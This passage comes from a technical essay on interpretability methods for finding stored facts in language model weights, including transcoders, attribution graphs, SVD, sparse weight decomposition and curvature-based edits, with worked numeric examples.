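The first term is the squared difference between the real layer's output and the transcoder's. The second is the sum of the activations, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Researchers run ordinary text through the model, record the layer's inputs and outputs, and adjust only the transcoder. A sparse autoencoder, an older, related method, reconstructs its own input, so it can show what a vector contains but not what a layer does to it.

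Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which model each came from. Judging each latent by the texts that activate it most, they found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents. This method checks a latent's read direction but not what the latent writes.

The loss also affects what kind of latent to expect. Suppose that at the name "Tiger Woods" one latent writes u_golf and a second writes u_California. Many transcoders weight each activation in the penalty by the length of the write vector. If both latents have activation z, together they cost

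z(‖u_golf‖ + ‖u_California‖)

Two latents that write u_golf and u_California separately, each with activation z, have a total sparsity penalty of z(‖u_golf‖ + ‖u_California‖). A single latent that writes the sum of the two vectors has a penalty of z‖u_golf + u_California‖, which is never larger. If the vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the penalty falls from 2z to about 1.41z. Since the reconstruction is identical, training should merge the two facts into one latent that represents Woods. A latent for a single fact is more likely to form at the last token of the prompt, where the vector holds information about both the person and the relation.

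### Skip connections and cross-layer writing

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a direct linear path from input to output:

TC_skip(x) = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x

This skip transcoder can reproduce the approximately linear part of the layer's computation without using any latents. This helps reconstruction but can make facts harder to find. The sparsity penalty doesn't apply to W_skip, so any facts that the layer stores like a linear outer-product memory could end up in that one dense matrix, which isn't split into readable units.

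The cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, changes where latents write. Each latent still reads at one layer, but it has a separate write vector for that layer's MLP output and for every later one. The reconstruction of the output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} z_k

where z_k holds the activations of the latents that read at layer k. The loss adds up the squared errors over all layers. For sparsity, it charges each latent λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖zᵢ), where dᵢ is now all the latent's write vectors joined end to end. Because tanh levels off, this is closer to counting active latents than to adding up their activations.

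Cross-layer transcoders write across layers because neighbouring layers often repeat or amplify each other's computations. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version replaced them with latents in layer 1. A lookup spread over several layers, such as Pythia's lookup of an athlete's sport, could therefore appear as a single latent.

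Transcoders reproduce the output of MLP layers with substantial error. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million latents had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the prompts that the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

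### Connections that don't depend on the input

It seems odd to call transcoders a weight-based method when researchers fit them to activations. The name refers to what one can do with them after training. While latent i is active, it contributes

dᵢ(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Apart from the constant bᵢdᵢ, this is the rank-one matrix dᵢeᵢᵀ multiplied by x. The matrix is the same for every text, and the input only determines whether the latent is on and how strongly.

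The same is true of connections between latents. If latent i writes to the residual stream and latent j reads from it in a later layer, the direct contribution of i to j at the same token is

zᵢ(x) · (dᵢ·eⱼ)

The dot product dᵢ·eⱼ, called a virtual weight, is the same for every text, while the activation zᵢ(x) varies. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps to activate a later latent. An ablation on one prompt can show this, but not whether a latent for English surnames would also activate the later one. The virtual weights cover all such pairs of latents at once. A connection through an attention head has an extra factor, the matrix the head uses to move information between tokens. The connection's strength on a given prompt also depends on the head's attention weights.

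Tokens can take the place of the earlier latent. In GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the read direction of one first-layer latent by each vocabulary token's vector. The highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could identify the latent as one for mostly Polish surnames without running the model on any text.

A search for fact latents would miss a fact that is represented only by the virtual weight between two latents. Suppose one latent stands for Woods and another for golf. Neither is specific to the fact that Woods plays golf, but their virtual weight d_Woods·e_golf could be. Someone with a good transcoder might then be able to read the model's facts from a table of these weights, with a row for each person and a column for each sport.

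Millions of latents share a residual stream with at most a few thousand dimensions, so they interfere with one another, and every pair in the table has a nonzero virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the strongest virtual weights of a latent that promotes names of games, and many led to latents with no clear connection to games. The results improved when they weighted each connection by how often its two latents are active together. But this correction makes the analysis depend on activations again, and it can rank a connection highly even when its virtual weight is tiny.

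### How many connections do anything?

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the problem in a model small enough to account for almost completely. Their transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, including those through attention. This gave 331 million virtual weights, which reproduce the original model's output exactly when combined with a correction for the transcoder's error.

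They gave each connection two scores. Its effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it, averaged over 537 million tokens. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when it is missing. Both are in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. For a connection of weight w from a source with activation s to output token j, the effectiveness is

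½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of the token. A large w therefore counts for little if token j is never a plausible continuation when the source is active.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection is about a thousandth as effective as the best connections from the same token, and its small effect is harmful. The transcoder can't be the cause, because this path runs straight from the input token to the output without passing through a latent. The large connection comes from fitting 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions.

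How much of the connection weight reflects real computation depends on how strict the criterion is. Removing the least effective 70% of the connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% helped on average, which would make well over 100 million helpful connections in the whole model. Most of these help very little: about 2.4% of all connections would account for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% for 99%. That 2.4% is still 8 million connections, nearly three times as many as the model has parameters.

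Averaging over so much text need not remove the connections behind rare facts. The cutoff for removing 70% of the connections was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token. A connection that changed the prediction by one nat on a single token out of the 537 million would score 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ and easily survive. It would be hard to find, though, because it would be one of about 100 million survivors. Its size wouldn't help much, since helpful and harmful connections occur at every size. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different choice of units would need far fewer connections, and they expect the same kind of interference between the components of a parameter decomposition.

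### Facts traced in Anthropic's models

Most work on facts with transcoders uses an attribution graph to study one prompt at a time, rather than the full table. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the possible outputs, and each edge is the activation of one latent multiplied by the weight of its connection to the next. Error nodes add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so the totals match the original model on that prompt. The graph uses the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. Researchers then prune the graph and group similar latents by hand.

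Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. They found two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general. The other starts at the name and activates basketball latents, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing either the Jordan group or the sport group had a large effect on the answer and a much smaller one on the other group, as expected if the paths run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball group also had a large effect on the answer.

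The sport group represents the relation and the basketball group represents the answer. The Jordan group roughly represents the entity, but its contents are mixed. It includes a layer-1 latent that already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", latents for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. None of the groups represents the fact itself. If the graph is right, the link between Jordan and basketball lies in the connections between the entity group and the answer group. The contributions from the two paths add up, much as Chughtai and colleagues found with other methods.

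A prompt that needs two facts gives a sharper test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". Inhibiting the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but barely changed the latents for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and switched on California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

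Here Texas is the answer to one fact and the subject of the next. The swap is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to reach the capital. Haiku's weights must also store the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California, because the intervention supplied only the state. In associative-memory terms, the California latents provide a working key, but the swap doesn't show which weights turn that key into "Sacramento".

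Haiku also has latents that track whether a name or answer is known. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model answers that it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" latents that are active by default in conversations with a user. For Michael Jordan, latents for known entities and known answers suppress this group. When the researchers activated those suppressing latents for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But activating the latents for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan.

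The "known answer" latents seem to respond to a familiar name, whether or not the model has the particular fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the latents that had been active for Jordan were also weakly active for Karpathy, so they aren't specific to one entity. Inhibiting them strongly enough led the model to decline to answer.

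The researchers selected these examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If no fact latent appears in the published graphs, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists, particularly because grouping latents by hand could hide a narrow one inside a broad group. Larger transcoders make this more likely because they divide general latents into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.

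### Changing a fact through its latents

If a latent stands for a fact, changing its write vector should change the fact the model recalls. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) edits facts this way in Gemma2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. It builds an attribution graph for the old answer, keeps the influential latents that are active on the subject's last token, and optimises their write vectors until the model gives the new answer. At run time, it applies the edit to the original model by adding the difference between the new and old write vectors, scaled by the latents' activations, to the model's own activations.

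The method has to recognise when a prompt is about an edited fact. For this, it compares the set A of latents it edited with the set B that it selects for the new prompt:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The method makes the change only if J exceeds a threshold; otherwise, the original model runs unchanged. With 20 edited latents, 18 selected ones and 15 in common, J would be 15/23, or about 0.65. The method therefore identifies a fact by a combination of latents, none of which has to be specific to that fact. Liu and colleagues report that models edited in this way keep their general abilities after 3,000 edits, while models edited by other methods deteriorate. That is useful for editing, but it is little evidence of how facts are stored.

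Their graphs do show where the influential latents are. For the first 1,000 facts in a standard editing dataset, about half of the selected latents were at the last token of the prompt, and more than 75% were at either that token or the last token of the subject. Geva and colleagues identified the same two positions.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, work in the opposite direction. They first edit the weights of Gemma-2-2B and then look for latents whose activity has changed. They make the edit with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers. In their main example, the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They then use the same unmodified cross-layer transcoder, which has 426,000 latents, to draw attribution graphs for the original and edited models.

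Across 500 single-fact edits, 94.4% of the latents in the edited model's graph counted as newly active on the prompt. To filter out noise, Friedman and Song discarded any latent whose activation changed no more than latents typically do on prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose facts should stay the same. After filtering, 14.0% of the latents in the edited model's graph counted as rising, and 3.2% of those in the original model's graph counted as falling. These included latents for the names of the old and new answers and for the history and geography surrounding them. In the Eiffel Tower example, the latents that became inactive were concentrated at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 25, where latents for the answer would be expected.

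To test whether the flagged latents matter, Friedman and Song changed their activity in the unedited model. Changing a single latent rarely shifted the answer. Activating the top 5% of rising latents together raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equally large set that they chose by overall influence on the output. The flagged latents were no better than the influential ones at suppressing the old answer, and they were worse after the noise filter. These results give little support to the idea that each fact has its own latent. Editing a single fact changed many latents, which mostly seem to represent the answer and things associated with it.

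### The replacement and the original weights

Even a latent used only for the golf fact would fail the first of the five conditions, because it would be part of the transcoder rather than the original network. Bushnaq and colleagues object that such methods explain a network with functions of a different form from its own, so the explanation is hard to relate to the parameters that do the computation.

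The objection becomes more precise if we ask which change to the weights would remove the latent. Switching off latent i in the original model means subtracting zᵢ(x)dᵢ from the MLP layer's output, which changes an activation and leaves every weight as it was. To get the same effect on every input by changing W_out, we would need a vector r such that

r·φ(x) = zᵢ(x) for all x

where φ(x) is the vector of the layer's neuron values. Subtracting dᵢrᵀ from W_out would then do the job. In other words, the latent's activation would have to be a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Nothing in the transcoder's loss requires this, since the latent applies its own nonlinearity to its own reading of x. Virtual weights have the same problem. As Turner and colleagues point out, each one is a product of several matrices, and no edit to the original parameters corresponds to removing just one.

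A transcoder can even contain a memory that the original layer lacks. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note that its author calls very preliminary, starts from a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate with two neurons:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the inputs the same vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed an extra latent that activated on p and output p, although the original layer does nothing special for p. This happened because training favours sparsity, and the extra latent handles p alone, while the true mechanism needs three active units.

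A famous name also recurs in the training text, so a latent for "Tiger Woods" may exist because it lets the transcoder use fewer activations. The original model must have memorised something about Woods too, so this latent has some basis in the model, unlike Olah's. But its neatness could come entirely from the transcoder.

Defenders of transcoders have two replies, which Olah and the circuit-tracing papers set out along with their weaknesses. The first is that a transcoder has little room to compute differently from the original model, because it has to match that model's activations after every layer. Olah compares this to two sorting algorithms whose memory must agree after each step, which probably makes them the same algorithm. But matching activations constrains the computation within a layer much less than the path from one layer to the next, and Olah's own counterexample has only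 one layer. If the golf fact is stored within a single MLP layer, the whole lookup happens between two points where the networks are compared.

Cross-layer transcoders loosen the constraint further, because a latent that reads at layer 1 can directly supply part of the output of layer 10. Their sparsity penalty also rises slowly as a latent writes to more layers. A latent that writes equally long vectors to four layers has a combined write vector only twice as long as that of a latent that writes to one, so its penalty is at most twice as large. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the consequence in a small network that computes a logical formula in several known steps. The transcoder can reproduce the network's behaviour with a sum of one-step shortcuts and leave out the intermediate results.

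This bias affects some of the Anthropic examples more than others. It removes intermediate steps, so it wouldn't explain the Texas step in the Dallas graph, which the California swap supports independently. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin alongside the two-step route, and the bias would produce that kind of shortcut. The layer-1 latent for "Michael Jordan" may also be a product of the bias, because recognising an athlete in Pythia took several layers that depended on one another's results, although the 18-layer model may work differently.

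The other reply is that researchers check their graphs by intervening in the original model. Across pairs of latents, the influence assigned by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier latent on the later one. This is substantial evidence for the graphs, but the agreement is local. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the replacement built for the prompt. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

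The tests in the case studies are even more lenient. Lindsey and colleagues usually change whole groups of latents, push them to negative values instead of zero, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Within that range, their procedure holds the MLP outputs fixed apart from the intervention, so some of the agreement is automatic. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final answer.

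Even a perfect result would test only half of a latent. Adding or removing the write vector dᵢ shows what later layers do with it, but not whether the original layer produces it by matching its input against eᵢ. The untested half matters more for a stored fact, because the fact is the link from the subject to the answer. The California swap would have worked equally well whichever weights normally write "California" into the residual stream.

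To test this half, Olah proposes comparing how the two networks respond to small changes in their input. At p, a small change to the first coordinate changes only the first output of the true layer, but with the extra latent it changes the first three outputs together. Adding a penalty for such differences to the loss removed the extra latent in the toy model, though it left some of the others slightly off. Olah doesn't recommend an exact match in real models, because overlapping features would blur the original layer's response too.

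Friedman and Song's experiment comes closest to testing a real fact, since they had put the new fact into the weights themselves. On prompts about the edited fact, the share of influence that they could trace back to the prompt through the graph's latents alone fell by a median of about 0.3. It barely changed on prompts about neighbouring subjects. They conclude that much of the changed computation had gone into the error nodes. Some loss was inevitable, because the transcoder was trained before the edit. But further training on the edited model's activations didn't restore the share, perhaps because the general encyclopedia text they used rarely mentioned the edited fact.

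## Factorising the weight matrices directly

Factorising a weight matrix mostly avoids the gap between a transcoder's latents and the original weights, because the pieces are matrices that exactly or nearly add up to the original. A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so every method needs a rule for choosing one. Researchers have tried making the pieces perpendicular, making them sparse, and ordering them by how strongly the model's loss depends on them. Unlike stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), none of these methods trains a predictor of which pieces each input needs, which is a serious handicap for finding stored facts.

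### Singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as

W = s₁u₁r₁ᵀ + s₂u₂r₂ᵀ + …

The read directions rᵢ are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions uᵢ. The numbers sᵢ are the sizes of the pieces, from largest to smallest. If no two sizes are equal, the decomposition is unique apart from the signs of the vectors. It takes no training and reproduces the matrix exactly.

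A matrix with two stored facts is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose Tiger Woods has the key (1, 0) and golf has the value (1, 0), while Kobe Bryant has the key (0.6, 0.8) and basketball has the value (0, 1). Adding up the two outer products gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its output is (1, 0.6) for Woods and (0.6, 1) for Bryant, so the right sport scores highest both times. Its SVD, rounded to two decimals, is

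W = 1.26 (0.71, 0.71)(0.89, 0.45)ᵀ + 0.63 (0.71, −0.71)(0.45, −0.89)ᵀ

The first read direction lies exactly halfway between the two keys, and the first write direction is an equal mix of golf and basketball. The outputs divide up like this:

| Key | First piece | Second piece | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woods | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.2, −0.2) | (1, 0.6) |
| Bryant | (0.8, 0.8) | (−0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 1) |

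The first piece is twice as large as the second but doesn't distinguish the athletes, so both answers are still right if we remove it. If we remove the second piece, golf and basketball tie for both athletes. We can't erase one fact and keep the other by removing either piece, but we could by subtracting the original outer product for Woods.

The SVD recovers the facts if the keys are perpendicular to one another, the values are too, and the facts have different strengths. If the strengths are equal, the singular values are also equal, and infinitely many decompositions are equally valid. The SVD also splits a 768 by 3,072 matrix into at most 768 pieces, far fewer than the number of facts the matrix could store.

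Singular vectors can still be readable. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites a 2022 post that found the singular vectors of transformer weight matrices highly interpretable. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) treated each piece of an MLP matrix in GPT-2 models as a detector joined to an effector. They ranked the pieces by how strongly the input activates them and how much they support a chosen next token. A few top-ranked pieces were enough to recover the prediction. But the two pieces in the example together also recover "golf" for Woods, even though neither is about golf. To show that a piece holds a fact, one would also have to show that other facts don't need it.

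### Dictionaries of weight vectors

A dictionary drops the requirement that directions be perpendicular and asks for sparsity instead. Each neuron p in an MLP layer has a write vector wₚ, and the method looks for a shared set of vectors bᵢ, called atoms, so that every write vector is a combination of only a few of them:

minimise Σₚ ‖wₚ − Σᵢ aₚᵢbᵢ‖², with few nonzero aₚᵢ

Multiplying an atom bᵢ by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores, shows which tokens the atom promotes. The coefficients aₚᵢ show which neurons use the atom. Together with bᵢ, they form a rank-one piece that adds up the values of those neurons and writes the total along bᵢ.

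Sharing atoms saves space only if several neurons use each atom. If 40 neurons write something about golf, they can all share one golf atom. This sharing merges the golfers' facts, as the shared golf component of a Hebbian memory does.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) use this kind of merging in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. They take a sparse autoencoder that others trained on the outputs of MLP layers and apply it to individual write vectors. They pick out the autoencoder's features for a concept, partly by hand, find the write vectors that activate those features strongly, and edit the concept out of them. The justification is that a layer's output is a weighted sum of its write vectors, so both lie in the same space. But the autoencoder may still split a single write vector incorrectly, because it is nonlinear and was trained only on sums. Erasing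 the concept of golf would also remove the model's knowledge of every golfer's sport, not just Woods's.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split one neuron at a time without a shared dictionary. Their method, ROTATE, relies on the idea that a vector for a single concept gives a few related tokens extreme scores and leaves the rest near the average. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised scores, measures this. For a neuron's weight vector w and the unembedding matrix U, ROTATE searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

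1 − cos(v, w) − λ log(1 + kurtosis(vU))

The cosine term keeps v close to w, and the last term rewards extreme scores. The method then masks the tokens with extreme scores and repeats the process, 50 times per weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels.

Some independent evidence supports using kurtosis. Other researchers had already identified neurons that each promote one concept, and the median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Across two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, 46 to 71% of channels passed, compared with 33 to 49%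 of sparse autoencoder features and about 20% for a random baseline.

This is close to the split that a neuron for Tiger Woods would need, with golf in one channel and California in another. However, Avrahamy and colleagues sampled neurons at random, and a random neuron's golf channel would apply to whichever people or phrases activate that neuron. Reading vectors through the unembedding also works best in middle and late layers, but Pythia looks up an athlete's sport in early layers. Those layers may write "golf" in a form that doesn't resemble the output token.

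### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Sparse Weight Decomposition, from August 2026, makes the atoms sparse too. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix W by a product AB and solve

minimise E‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

Here h is a row vector of inputs to the matrix (for W_out, the neuron values), and the average is over a sample of text. Column i of A and row i of B form unit i. The unit reads only from the neurons where its column is nonzero and writes only to the residual stream coordinates where its row is nonzero.

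Finding the best sparse factors is computationally intractable, so Yan and colleagues borrow an approximate solver from research on model compression. The solver limits the number of nonzero entries in A and B separately, then alternates between them, improving one while the other stays fixed. To improve a factor, it repeatedly solves a least-squares problem, sets all but the largest entries to zero, and carries a correction for the resulting error into the next least-squares problem. Finally, it freezes A and the positions of B's nonzero entries, and refits the values of those entries.

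The approximation needs very little text. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Yan and colleagues replaced W_out with factors that have half as many nonzero entries as the original. According to the *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* page, 16,384 tokens were enough to keep the increase in loss below 0.001. A transcoder needed around a million tokens to do as well. For one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, 2,048 tokens were enough.

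Yan and colleagues found the units behind a behaviour by ranking units by their estimated effect on the right answer. They then switched off either the top units or all the others, replacing their activations with average values. They used four tasks: comparing years, identifying which of two people is the indirect object, completing a function's documentation, and choosing a pronoun that fits a name. On GPT-2, preserving or destroying performance took far fewer connections with the sparse units than with either a transcoder or a modified form of adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Qwen models showed the same pattern.

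An exact SVD of the GPT-2 matrix also needed more connections than the sparse version, but some of the difference comes from counting each nonzero entry as a connection. Each SVD piece has 3,840 nonzero entries. If the sparse version has 768 units, each has about 1,540, so the SVD would need about 2.5 times as many connections even if both methods used the same number of pieces.

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once. The errors accumulated, and the loss rose to 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, about the same loss as a model they had trained to be sparse from the start on 140 times as much text. But retraining changes the factors, so anything they contain about a fact could partly come from the retraining rather than the original weights.

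None of the four tasks tests a fact like Woods's sport. The pronoun task is the closest, since a model has to memorise which pronoun usually goes with a name, but thousands of names share just two answers. The experiment that most resembles a single-association test used the prompt "The opposite of up is". Yan and colleagues took the read direction of one unit in layer 8 and added to the original weights a rank-one matrix that raises the score of "down" relative to "left" whenever an input points in that direction. The gap between the two scores grew by 0.216, which raises the odds of "down" over "left" by about 24%. The average KL divergence on seven unrelated factual prompts was only 0.00004.

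For the same gain, a random unit and a standard fine-tuning method both caused more side effects than this unit, but an edit that used the prompt's own activation as its read direction, much as ROME uses a key, caused fewer. The unit's read direction is therefore fairly selective, but the experiment doesn't show that the unit stores the link from "up" to "down", because Yan and colleagues supplied the write direction themselves.

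There are also too few units. When Yan and colleagues factorised W_out in all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, they had 9,208 units to rank, or about 767 per matrix. If each matrix held as many facts as the best random memory of 768 dimensions, about 28,700, each unit would have to serve 37 facts on average. Using 28,700 units per matrix with the same total number of nonzero entries would leave each unit with about 41 connections, which would be enough only if the model stored each fact in a few neurons and a few coordinates.

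The example with Woods and Bryant shows how much depends on that assumption. Splitting its matrix by fact takes five nonzero entries in the two read and two write vectors, while the SVD takes eight, so a preference for sparsity rules out the SVD. But another split also takes five:

W = (1, 0.6)(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 0.8)(0, 1)ᵀ

The first piece here writes both sports. Rotating the output space by 45 degrees gives golf the value (0.71, 0.71) and basketball the value (−0.71, 0.71). The split by fact then has seven nonzero entries, while the SVD and the other split have six each. The rotation has changed which decomposition is sparsest, even though the facts and the geometry between them are the same. Neurons have meaningful axes because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. There is much less reason to treat the axes of the residual stream as meaningful, since one can rotate the whole space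 and adjust the other matrices to compensate without changing the model's predictions.

Yan and colleagues say that the units can depend on the objective, the sample of text, the starting point and the sparsity budget, and they don't claim to have found a unique decomposition.

### What a method gains and loses without data

Sparse Weight Decomposition also has a version that uses no text. It treats all input directions as equally important and minimises ‖W − AB‖². With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original GPT-2 matrix, this version had a relative error of 0.366 in the weights, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations. But the fitted version predicted text better at high sparsity, because its errors fell in directions that the model seldom uses.

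Factorising the weights without data gives rare facts as much importance as common ones. An error of 0.415 means that the fitted factors leave out about 17% of the matrix's squared size. At the same sparsity, the published factors raise GPT-2's loss by only 0.008, but this loss is an average over ordinary text, so a model could lose facts about thousands of minor athletes without raising it noticeably. A method that uses no text also avoids the gaps in any particular sample, and it can run on every saved version of a model during training.

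However, the weights alone don't show which inputs occur, so they can't rule out a split into terms for people who don't exist. Without real keys, a method has to rely on a general assumption such as sparsity or high kurtosis. These methods usually use some data at the next stage anyway. ROTATE finds its channels without running the model, but its descriptions of them rely partly on passages from a sample of two million tokens.

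### Ordering directions by curvature

Besides weighting the errors, data can help estimate how sensitive the loss is to each part of a matrix. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They measure sensitivity by curvature, which, near the end of training, is high in directions where moving the weights a little raises the loss sharply and close to zero in directions where the same move barely affects it.

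Calculating the curvature for every pair of weights is impossible in a large model, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. They run about 20 million tokens through the model and record, for each matrix, its input a and the gradient g of the loss with respect to its output. From these they compute two averages:

Q = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]

The eigenvectors vⱼ of Q are perpendicular read directions, and the eigenvalue μⱼ measures how strongly typical inputs point along vⱼ. The eigenvectors uᵢ of G are perpendicular write directions, and λᵢ measures how much the loss depends on what the matrix writes along uᵢ. In this basis the matrix is

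W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

and the curvature of each term is approximately λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the terms with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and it deletes the rest. In their main experiment, Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers.

This does not preserve memorised text, even though earlier research had linked memorised examples to high curvature, because that research measured one example at a time rather than an average over many. In an invented example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 on one example in a million and zero on all others has an average curvature of 0.001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on every example has an average of 1. Different memorised examples depend on different directions, so each of those directions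 has a low average curvature, while the directions that many inputs share keep a high one.

The edit affected different tasks very differently:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of training passages word for word; afterwards, it could recite only 3.4%. On famous quotations, which played no part in tuning the edit, the figure fell to 16.1%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. But the model could still reason logically, which general damage wouldn't explain.

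The arithmetic errors were sometimes very narrow. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original did up to 20 + 80 + 160, then gave the sum as 220. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the original model memorised such sums or calculates them with precise machinery it rarely uses. The same doubt applies to every task in the table, because low average curvature shows only that few inputs depend strongly on a direction.

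The most relevant result here is that the edit hardly reduced accuracy when the model answered from a supplied text, but did when it had to recall the fact itself. The edit must therefore have damaged the recall of facts more than the ability to understand and answer a question. Rare facts suffered most: accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on common relations, such as the largest city of a country, barely changed.

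Still, most recalled facts survived an edit that removed almost all recitation. This may be partly because the edit changed three late layers, while Pythia had largely finished looking up an athlete's sport by layer 6. OLMo may work similarly.

The curvature basis may also matter less than these results suggest. Merullo and colleagues tried a simpler edit, truncating the SVD of the matrices in one layer, and tuned it the same way. It cut recitation of the training passages to 3.0% and of the quotations to 17.5%, at about the same perplexity. In a 1B model, however, the curvature edit did better on quotations, leaving 27.7% recited compared with 39.6% for the SVD edit.

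These edits separate out the class of weights that few inputs depend on, but isolating single facts in the same basis would be hard. In the Woods and Bryant example, ignoring the gradients, if both names are equally common, the eigenvectors of Q are the sum and the difference of their keys, the same two read directions as in the SVD. The difference is the flatter one, and deleting it gives golf and basketball equal scores for both athletes. If instead 99% of the mentions are of Woods, the top eigenvector is almost exactly Woods's key, and the flat one is the part of Bryant's key that doesn't overlap with it. After we delete the flat direction, the output for Woods is still about (1, 0.6), but the output for Bryant is (0.6, 0.36), so the model now gives Bryant's sport as golf. As in OLMo, the edit removes the rare fact but keeps the common one.

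With thousands of rare facts, the flat directions no longer match individual keys. GPT-2's W_out has 2.36 million terms uᵢvⱼᵀ, but these use only 3,072 read directions, all perpendicular to one another, so overlapping keys have to share directions. Many of the smallest eigenvalues may also be nearly equal, in which case small changes in the sample of text can rotate their eigenvectors into one another. This hardly affects an edit that deletes all of them, but it makes any single eigenvector arbitrary. Merullo and colleagues warn that estimates for the flattest directions may be numerically unstable.

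### Directions from the gradients of single examples

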